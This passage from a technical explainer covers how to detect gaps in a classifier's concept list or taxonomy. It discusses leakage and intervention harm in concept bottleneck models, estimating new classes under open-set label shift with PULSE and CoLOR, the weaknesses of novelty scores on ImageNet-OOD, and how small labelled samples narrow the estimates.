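Correcting every concept exposes this kind of leakage. Once a person sets "black feathers" to 1 for both birds, the model gives them the same label, which is wrong for one of them. When a correct label becomes wrong after every concept is set to its true value, the team should suspect leakage and look for a missing concept.

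Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes the same information without needing true concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) credits Havasi and colleagues with introducing models that use only rounded predictions in 2022. But a drop in accuracy after rounding doesn't measure leakage exactly, because soft scores also express real uncertainty. For example, a score of 0.55 for a yellow beak in deep shade shows that the label step shouldn't rely on that concept, and rounding the score to 1 hides the uncertainty.

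Models with rounded scores also need more corrections. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), they started with much lower accuracy than the alternatives and improved slowly over the first few corrections, but reached high accuracy after many. A team that stopped early might blame the concept list for errors that came from the concept predictor.

### Side channels for missing concepts

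Some designs deliberately let the model use information beyond the listed concepts. Koh and colleagues suggested adding a *side channel*, a direct path from the picture to the label, for cases where the list is incomplete. They warned that this path might also carry information about the listed concepts, so correcting a concept would not fully remove the model's earlier mistake.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes a version of this that Havasi and colleagues built in 2022. The model learns the missing information explicitly in a side channel of hard values. It also predicts the concepts in sequence, so each can depend on earlier ones, and correcting one can change others. This makes corrections more useful to an expert but less useful for diagnosis, because the improvement may come from concepts the expert did not correct.

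In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested a related side-channel design on deliberately shortened concept lists. They kept a random quarter of the bird concepts, and a random tenth of the 85 concepts in a task with 50 kinds of animal. The table gives the share of correct labels before any corrections.

| Task and list | Plain bottleneck | With a side channel | Difference, in points |
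|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, full list | 71.0% | 73.7% | 2.7 |
| Birds, a quarter of the list | 56.5% | 72.1% | 15.7 |
| Animals, full list | 87.5% | 88.2% | 0.7 |
| Animals, a tenth of the list | 76.3% | 89.4% | 13.1 |

With a side channel, removing three-quarters of the bird concepts lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, and accuracy on the animals rose slightly. Someone who watched only the accuracy of these models would not notice that most of the concepts were missing. The difference in accuracy between the two designs is much more informative, since it grew by about 13 points in both tasks when the researchers shortened the list.

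The difference is still only a rough measure of a gap. It can be too large because the side channel may also make up for mistakes in scoring the listed concepts, or too small because the plain model's soft scores can leak information about unlisted ones.

Measures of the concepts can miss the gap too. With 22 bird concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 study compared a model that had 500 extra side-channel values with an independently trained model that had none. The first got 73.3% of species right and the second 47.6%. Their concept scores were nearly equal, at 93.7% and 93.9% on a scale where 50% is chance. For each species, the two models also shared an average of 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights in the label step, about as many as two independently trained models with different random starting points.

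Espinosa Zarlenga argues from such results that leakage is often necessary and can be harmless, because real lists are usually incomplete and a model limited to them will be inaccurate. The side-channel model also responded well to corrections, because its training penalised labels that were still wrong after all the concepts had been corrected. This is a good argument for allowing leakage in a model built to label birds. But leakage makes the model less suitable for diagnosis, because supplying the true concepts can appear to fix a label that actually depends on the side channel. A team that wants to test its list should train a second model with rounded scores and no side channel.

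### When a correction makes the label worse

Verghese and colleagues studied corrections that make labels less accurate, which they call *intervention harm*. They measure it as the average error after correcting a set of concepts minus the average error before, with the side channel held fixed.

Suppose, for example, that the concept predictor always misses the yellow beaks of blackbirds in deep shade. The side channel registers the shade, and the label step learns that a black bird in the shade without a yellow beak is a blackbird. If a person then corrects the beak concept, the label step receives a yellow beak with deep shade, which never occurred in training. It may output any label, even though the concepts are now all correct.

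Espinosa Zarlenga proposed two conditions for harmless leakage. The side channel should contain whatever the picture adds to the listed concepts, and information about each listed concept should stay in that concept's own score. Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting the concepts can still raise the error by an arbitrarily large amount, even when the second condition holds exactly and the first is arbitrarily close to holding. The proof shows only that such cases exist, but in their experiments they also found more harm when the concept list was incomplete.

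Most people who use a concept bottleneck model will correct only a few concepts. Training a model to do well after all its concepts are corrected reduced the harm from correcting all of them, but didn't reliably prevent harm when only some were corrected. Verghese and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any correction that raises the error, which substantially reduced the harm from partial corrections. A label that gets worse after one correction is not evidence that the correction was wrong or that a concept is missing.

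### Unfamiliar pictures

A change in the pictures can also lower accuracy even when the list of concepts is as good as before. Koh and colleagues tested this by pasting each bird species onto one kind of background for training and another for testing. The bottleneck models misidentified the species in 48% to 50% of the test pictures, compared with 63% for an ordinary network. They also got about 7% of the concepts wrong, roughly twice as many as on the normal photographs. The new backgrounds did not change which concepts distinguish the species, so the right remedy was to predict the concepts better rather than add more of them.

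In a plain bottleneck model, correcting every concept removes this kind of error, because the label step then receives the same input whether the photograph is clean or not. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues confirmed this in 2025 by adding speckled noise to the pictures. With all concepts corrected, the plain model was as accurate on noisy pictures as on clean ones. Models designed to leak were still much less accurate on the noisy pictures, because the noise had also distorted the leaked information, which correcting the concepts did not repair. The researchers call this *leakage poisoning*.

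The errors that remain in a poisoned model can look like a gap in the concept list, because the label is still wrong when every concept is correct. To check, a team can correct all the concepts for clean and noisy copies of the same pictures. Any gap in the list affects both copies equally, so a difference in accuracy must come from the leaked information.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also propose, as a minimum standard, that a corrected model should do at least as well as a classifier that sees only the corrected concepts. Their own design, MixCEM, usually met this standard. MixCEM reduces the leaked information for a concept when its prediction is uncertain, which happens more often on unfamiliar pictures. It doesn't help when the noise is so heavy that the expert can't recognise the concept either.

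If users from a region with many ravens join, the mix of birds in the photos changes. Accuracy then falls even when a model with a plain bottleneck is given the true concepts, because the list never had a concept for ravens. The chatbot's list of categories had likewise always lacked one that its casual users needed.

### Where the true concepts come from

All these checks need true concept labels, which most monitoring teams don't have. For the bird collection, crowd workers labelled 312 attributes in each photograph, about 3.7 million labels in total, before Koh and colleagues reduced the list to 112. The checks also need the correct final label for each item.

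Mistakes in the "true" concepts can look like a missing concept. Two radiologists graded each knee X-ray, and a third helped settle important disagreements, but only one radiologist assessed most of the concepts. If that person overlooked a bone spur, the X-ray could have the same recorded concepts as a healthier knee but a different grade.

Some concepts are also too rare for a model to learn. Koh and colleagues left out eight of the 18 available X-ray concepts, including cysts, because at least 95% of the training X-rays lacked them. Including them had made the grades less accurate. A repair test based only on accuracy would have rejected these concepts, even though radiologists consider them relevant to arthritis.

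A team that monitors chatbot requests could write a short list of yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the user wants to change an existing account, and have people label a few hundred requests. Those labels would be enough to test the most common combinations of concepts, but not to correct concepts in live traffic. Another model could label the concepts more cheaply, but it would add its own mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used model-supplied labels for one image collection, and they suspect that labeling errors partly explain why MixCEM fell short of their minimum standard there.

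## What unlabelled data can and cannot show about a new class

Most of the checks so far need people to label items. It would take less work to compare old, labelled data with new, unlabelled data and calculate how large a missing category is. Researchers have worked out when this is possible. They call the missing category a *new class*, and its share of the new data is the uncovered share.

### One set of data, three answers

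Suppose a taxonomy has a single category, the known class, and every item is of type A or type B. The type can be any property a computer can read from an unlabelled item, such as whether a request contains a question mark. The old data contained only the known class and were 60% A and 40% B. The new data are 45% A and 55% B. The table shows three explanations for this change, in percent of all new items.

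| Explanation | Known class | New class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New class of 25%, found only in B | 45 A, 30 B | 0 A, 25 B | 45 A, 55 B |
| New class of 50%, split 30/70 | 30 A, 20 B | 15 A, 35 B | 45 A, 55 B |
| No new class, but the known class has changed | 45 A, 55 B | None | 45 A, 55 B |

All three fit exactly, and more unlabelled items would only measure the 45% and 55% more precisely.

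The first two answers assume that the known class is still 60% A. If so, the new class must make up at least 25% of all items. If it were only 20%, A items from the known class alone would make up 48% of all items (80% × 60%), which is more A than the data contain. Any share from 25% to 100% fits. A team can conclude that the share is 25% only if it also assumes that the new class contains no A items, and it needs outside knowledge to conclude that the share is 50%, such as that 30% of the new class is A.

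The third answer drops the assumption that the known class has stayed the same. A change in users can be enough to alter it. Suppose one group's items are 80% A and another's are 30% A, and the second group grows from 40% to 70% of the traffic. The known class then goes from 60% A to 45% A, although neither group's items have changed. If the known class can change freely and the new class can contain anything, the data fit any share for the new class from 0% to 100%.

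Type B could also mean that a classifier put the item in the residual category. In that case, correcting for known classifier errors with a false residual rate of 40% gives the first two answers at detection rates of 100% and 70%.

### Open-set label shift

Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, worked out what a team must assume to get a single answer. In *open-set label shift*, the known classes may become more or less common and one new class may appear, but each known class must look as it did before. In their example of medical diagnosis, diseases become more or less common while their symptoms stay the same, and then a new disease such as COVID-19 appears.

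With *k* known classes, the new data are a mixture:

*q(x) = π₀p₀(x) + π₁p₁(x) + … + πₖpₖ(x)*

Here *q(x)* is how often items of type *x* occur in the new data, *pⱼ(x)* is how often they occur within class *j*, and *πⱼ* is class *j*'s share of the new data. Class 0 is the new class. A team can measure *q* from the new data and *p₁* to *pₖ* from the old data, but not *p₀* or any of the shares.

A unique answer generally requires *weak positivity*. There must be a set of types that never occur in the new class, so that *p₀(x) = 0* for every *x* in the set. Within this set, no known class's frequencies can be a weighted sum of the others' (the table of *pⱼ(x)* must have full column rank).

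Weak positivity isn't enough, because it may be impossible to tell from the data which types are absent from the new class. Garg and colleagues give an example with two known classes and five types. The last two columns show the percentage points left for the new class after subtracting the known classes.

| Type | Class 1 | Class 2 | New data | Remainder, first answer | Remainder, second answer |
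|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 56% | 35.6% | 6.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 20.7% | 2.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 9.0% | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 10% | 4% | 4.2% | 0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 30.5% | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| Size of new class | | | | 40% | 31% |

In the first answer, the two known classes each make up 30% of the new data, and the new class has no examples of types 3 or 4. In the second, the known classes make up 19% and 50%, and the new class has no examples of types 1 or 2.

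Either of two stronger conditions gives a unique answer. Under *strong positivity*, each known class has at least one type that no other class produces, including the new one. For class *j* there is an *x* with *pⱼ(x) > 0* and *pᵢ(x) = 0* for every other class *i*. Its share is then

*πⱼ = smallest value of q(x) / pⱼ(x) over all types x that occur in class j*

In the A/B example, the ratios are 45/60 = 0.75 for A and 55/40 = 1.375 for B. The known class therefore makes up 75% of the new data, and the new class 25%.

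The other condition is *separability*, which requires that the new class share no types with the known classes and that the known classes have distinguishable profiles. The A/B data contradict this condition if the known class looks the same as before. Under separability, the new class could not contain A or B, so the known class would have to produce the 45/55 split by itself.

With only one known class, unlabelled data can never contradict strong positivity. The smallest ratio is never above 1 and the remainder is never negative, so the formula always gives an answer. If the known class has merely changed from 60% A to 45% A, the formula still gives a new class share of 25%. With several known classes, the estimated shares may add up to more than 100%, which would show that an assumption is wrong.

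Knowing the size of the new class also doesn't identify its members. If 25 of every 55 B items are new and the team can see only each item's type, the best it can do is give every B item a 45% chance of being new.

### How PULSE estimates the new class

Garg and colleagues propose a method, PULSE, that uses a classifier's scores in place of types, because requests and photographs don't come in a handful of types. It relies on strong positivity and has five steps.

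1. Train a classifier to distinguish the known classes, using part of the old data.
2. Estimate how common each known class is in the new data. Suppose 50% of old billing requests get a billing score above 0.9, and 10% of the new requests do. If only billing requests score that high, they make up 10/50, or 20%, of the new data. PULSE chooses the threshold that gives the smallest ratio after adding a margin for sampling error, which grows when few items score above the threshold.
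3. Scale these estimates so that they add up to 100%, and resample the old data in those proportions. The resampled data should now resemble the known part of the new data.
4. Train a second classifier to tell the resampled old data from the new data. Many of the new items belong to known classes, and a large network could simply memorise them as new. PULSE therefore estimates the known share, sets aside that share of the new items, choosing those that look most like old ones, and trains on the rest. It repeats this until the classifier stops improving.
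5. Combine the two classifiers. The second gives the chance that an item is new, and the first divides the remaining probability among the known classes.

Subtracting the step 2 estimates from 100% would be simpler, but those estimates tend to be slightly too high, and the errors add up. With 50 known classes, overestimating each by 0.4 percentage points would hide a new class that makes up 20% of the data.

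Garg and colleagues compared PULSE with this kind of subtraction and with a single classifier trained to tell old data from new. The table gives the average error in the estimated size of the new class, in percentage points.

| Data | Subtraction | Old-versus-new classifier | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 3.6 | 33.1 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photos) | 29.8 | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| Entity30 (photos) | 39.4 | 13.5 | 5.4 |
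| Newsgroups-20 (text) | 37.3 | 17.6 | 6.1 |
| Tabula Muris (biology) | 30.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| BreakHis (tumour images) | 5.9 | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| DermNet (skin diseases) | 31.3 | 8.3 | 4.3 |

PULSE had the smallest error on six of the seven. On CIFAR-10, it recognised 88.4% of the new items and classified 91.8% of the known ones correctly. On CIFAR-100, those figures were 63.5% and 67.2%.

The new class made up between 22% and 64% of the new data in these tests, so an estimate that was off by five percentage points was still useful. A monitoring team is usually looking for a much smaller class. In the chatbot example, the uncovered share rose from 1.8% to 3.4%, and an error of five points would hide both the missing category and its growth.

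The tests also met the main assumption by design. Garg and colleagues split the examples of each known class at random between the old and new data, so each class looked the same in both. They leave to future work the cases where known classes change in appearance.

They also prove an upper limit on the error in the known classes' estimated shares, if each class has a score threshold that only its own items exceed. When the number of classes doubles, keeping the same limit takes about eight times as many old items and four times as many new ones.

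### New classes that arrive while known ones change

A team often has reason to think that its known classes have changed too. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) allows for this. In a *background shift*, the known classes can change in both frequency and make-up, as long as every kind of known item in the new data also occurred in the old data. For example, indoor photographs might include more shops and fewer offices than before, but no kind of room that the old data lacked.

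They prove that strong positivity is no longer enough under background shift. In some cases, no method can be guaranteed to do better than chance, even though a perfect classifier exists. They instead assume separability, meaning that some classifier can tell new items from known ones without error. Under this assumption, any new class must consist of kinds of item absent from the old data.

Under this assumption, the third answer in the A/B example is correct. The old data contained both types, so a shift from one to the other counts as background shift, and the new class makes up 0% of the new data. If the new data were instead 40% A, 50% B and 10% an unseen type C, the new class would make up 10%, however much the proportions of A and B had changed.

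Their method, CoLOR, looks for the largest part of the new data that a detector can flag while flagging almost none of the old data. One network contains a classifier for the known classes and several detectors, each trained for a different possible size of the new class. Using data kept out of training, CoLOR selects the detector that flags the most new data among those that flag less than 1% of the old data.

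Because of the 1% allowance, a kind of request that made up 0.5% of the old data and 10% of the new data could be mistaken for a new class, even though the taxonomy has always covered it.

Separability guarantees that a method can find the new class given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. For limited data, Chaudhari and colleagues analyse a simplified problem with one known class. An ordinary old-versus-new classifier can fail on this problem because it learns the biggest difference between the two datasets, which is the background shift when the new class is small. According to their theorem, CoLOR's rule succeeds where the ordinary classifier does worse than chance. But the theorem's published conditions seem to contradict one another. With *m* new items, one condition requires the new class's signal to be at least 16/√m, while two others together limit it to 2/√m. This may be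 a misprint, but for now the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

The clearest experiment used photographs of places. The known classes were indoor scenes, and the new class was a kind of outdoor scene that made up about 7% of the new data on average. The researchers created a background shift by changing the mix of rooms. The table gives the *AUROC*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen new-class item gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one (guessing scores 0.5). It also gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged items that belong to the new class (guessing scores about 0.07).

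| Method | AUROC, no background shift | AUROC, background shift | Precision-recall, no background shift | Precision-recall, background shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old-versus-new classifier | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| PULSE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| CoLOR | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Background shift nearly halved the old-versus-new classifier's precision-recall score but barely affected CoLOR. PULSE did badly even without the shift, when the known classes should have looked much as before. This may be because the new class was small. Chaudhari and colleagues found that existing methods got worse as the new class shrank.

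CoLOR's advantage was smaller on other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.77 on CIFAR-100 and 0.79 on Amazon reviews, compared with 0.76 for the next best method on each. AUROC measures how well a method picks out new items, not how accurately it estimates how many there are.

Requests are often harder to tell apart than indoor and outdoor scenes. Many out-of-scope requests in CLINC150 look like ordinary ones, and the questions about changing a working PIN resembled those about forgotten and blocked PINs. If a new kind of request overlaps with known ones in everything the model can measure, CoLOR's rule will treat the overlap as background shift and underestimate the size of the new class.

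### What novelty scores respond to

Many monitoring systems give each item a novelty score, based on the classifier's confidence or on distance from known examples. They raise an alarm when the scores go up, but don't estimate the size of a new class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tested whether such scores respond to new classes or to familiar classes that look different.

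The researchers needed pictures of new things that otherwise looked like the known ones. Their 1,000 known classes came from ImageNet-1K, part of a much larger image collection. They took the new classes from the same collection and removed any that overlapped with known ones or that people could barely tell apart from them, as with violas and violins. Selecting the classes by hand took 20 hours, and checking the images took another six. The final set had 31,807 images in 637 classes.

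Yang and colleagues tested nine novelty scores on 13 image networks. The table gives the average AUROC, as a percentage, for four of the scores. Each column compares the new-class images with a different set of known-class images.

| Novelty score | Ordinary photos | Corrupted photos | Artistic renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
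| Energy (from the classifier's raw outputs) | 79.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.8 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| Distance to nearest known examples | 59.3 | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

All nine scores fell below 50% on artistic renditions and sketches, so they usually rated a restyled picture of a known class as more novel than a photograph of a new one. The nearest-example score made this error for about 74% of the pairs with sketches. The newer methods also helped little on ordinary photos, where the best reached 80.7%, compared with 79.8% for the highest class probability.

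Yang and colleagues found that three of the newer novelty scores responded more strongly to artistic renditions than to new-class photos, even when both were equally far from their nearest known image, as measured by a separate network. They matched the distances because a sketch may differ more from a photograph than one photograph does from another, which would make a higher novelty score reasonable.

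Small changes to an image can also change its familiarity scores. A network recognised a photograph of an ostrich with nearly 100% confidence, and the photograph ranked as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images on three newer scores. After the researchers zoomed in, the network was still 98% confident, but on two of those scores the ostrich ranked as more familiar than only about 61% of the new-class images.

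The scores responded to appearance even in networks with random, untrained weights, for which no image is familiar. Blurred images scored as novel and noisy ones as familiar, while detection of the new-class photographs stayed near chance.

Novelty scores can still be a reasonable way to find items that the classifier gets wrong for any reason, although they don't identify the cause. Yang and colleagues tested the classifier's highest class probability as a novelty score, counting both new classes and misclassified images from known classes as targets. It scored 86.9% on ordinary photos and 76.8% on sketches.

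Later work has mostly confirmed the problem. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on features from existing networks, using labelled examples of both known and new images. Even this classifier could not clearly separate the ImageNet-OOD images from the known ones, so the features lacked some of the information needed to tell them apart. Limiting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful features raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average, but the features that helped with one set of new images made detection worse on others. A team would need to know what the new class looks like before it could choose the right features.

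Known and new items can also change appearance together, for example when the weather changes in street camera footage. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports that when this happens, the performance of methods based on the training data drops to around 0.5. In medical and industrial images, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) found that detection depended on the colour of an unexpected artefact, and that this degraded feature-based scores more than confidence-based ones.

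The scores don't reliably detect changes in appearance either. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled* (2026) found them poorly suited to small changes and better at large ones, such as artistic renditions. A lack of alarms is therefore weak evidence that the data haven't changed.

### What a few labels add

Using batches of small photographs, Oda (2026), in *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task*, compared novelty scores with a method that uses labels. Some batches had unchanged photographs from five known classes, some had photographs from those classes with altered colours or lighting, and in others half the photographs came from new classes. Novelty scores separated the batches with new classes from the unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00, but from the altered ones with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.57.

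The method with labels reached 0.99 on the second task. It trains one network to tell old data from new using image features alone, and another using both features and labels. If the second network does better, the relation between images and labels has changed, not just the images' appearance. But the high score probably came mostly from the labels. They marked every new item as "other", so anyone who had them could have simply counted the "others" in each batch.

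Oda also explains that a team can't replace people's labels with a model's predictions from the same images, because those predictions contain no information beyond the images. A person's judgement, a later outcome or another source of data about the item can add information.

In the A/B example, labelling 20 A items and 20 B items would be enough to tell the three answers apart.

| Explanation | Expected new items among 20 A | Expected new items among 20 B | Share of A in the known class |
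|---|---|---|---|
| New class of 25%, found only in B | 0 | 9 | 60% |
| New class of 50%, split 30/70 | 7 | 13 | 60% |
| No new class, but the known class has changed | 0 | 0 | 45% |

The labels can also limit how wrong an assumption might be. If labellers find no new items among 100 A items, up to about 3% of A items could still be new. If the known class looks as it did before, the new class then makes up between 25% and 27% of the data. Without the labels, the range would be 25% to 100%.

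If we also label 100 B items, we don't need to assume anything about the make-up of either class. If 45 of them are new, the new class is 45% × 0% + 55% × 45%, or about 25% of the data, give or take about five points. We can use the same labels to check whether the known class is still 60% A.

Without labels, an alarm can give only a lower limit on the share of requests that no existing category covers, and that limit depends on an assumption. Suppose a score used to flag 2% of covered chatbot requests and now flags 5% of all requests. If it still flags 2% of the covered ones, at least 3.1% of all requests must be uncovered. A team needs fresh labels to check whether the 2% rate still holds, just as it does to check the correction for known classifier errors.

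Novelty scores can also help a team choose which items to label. Suppose a score flags 500 of 10,000 requests. Labellers read 100 of the flagged requests and find 40 uncovered, then read 200 of the unflagged requests and find two. The estimated uncovered share is 5% × 40% + 95% × 1%, or about 3%, and about a third of the uncovered requests were not flagged. The 1% rate is very uncertain because it is based on only two uncovered requests, so the total could be anywhere from about 2% to 5%. To narrow that range, the team should use most of its remaining labels on unflagged requests.
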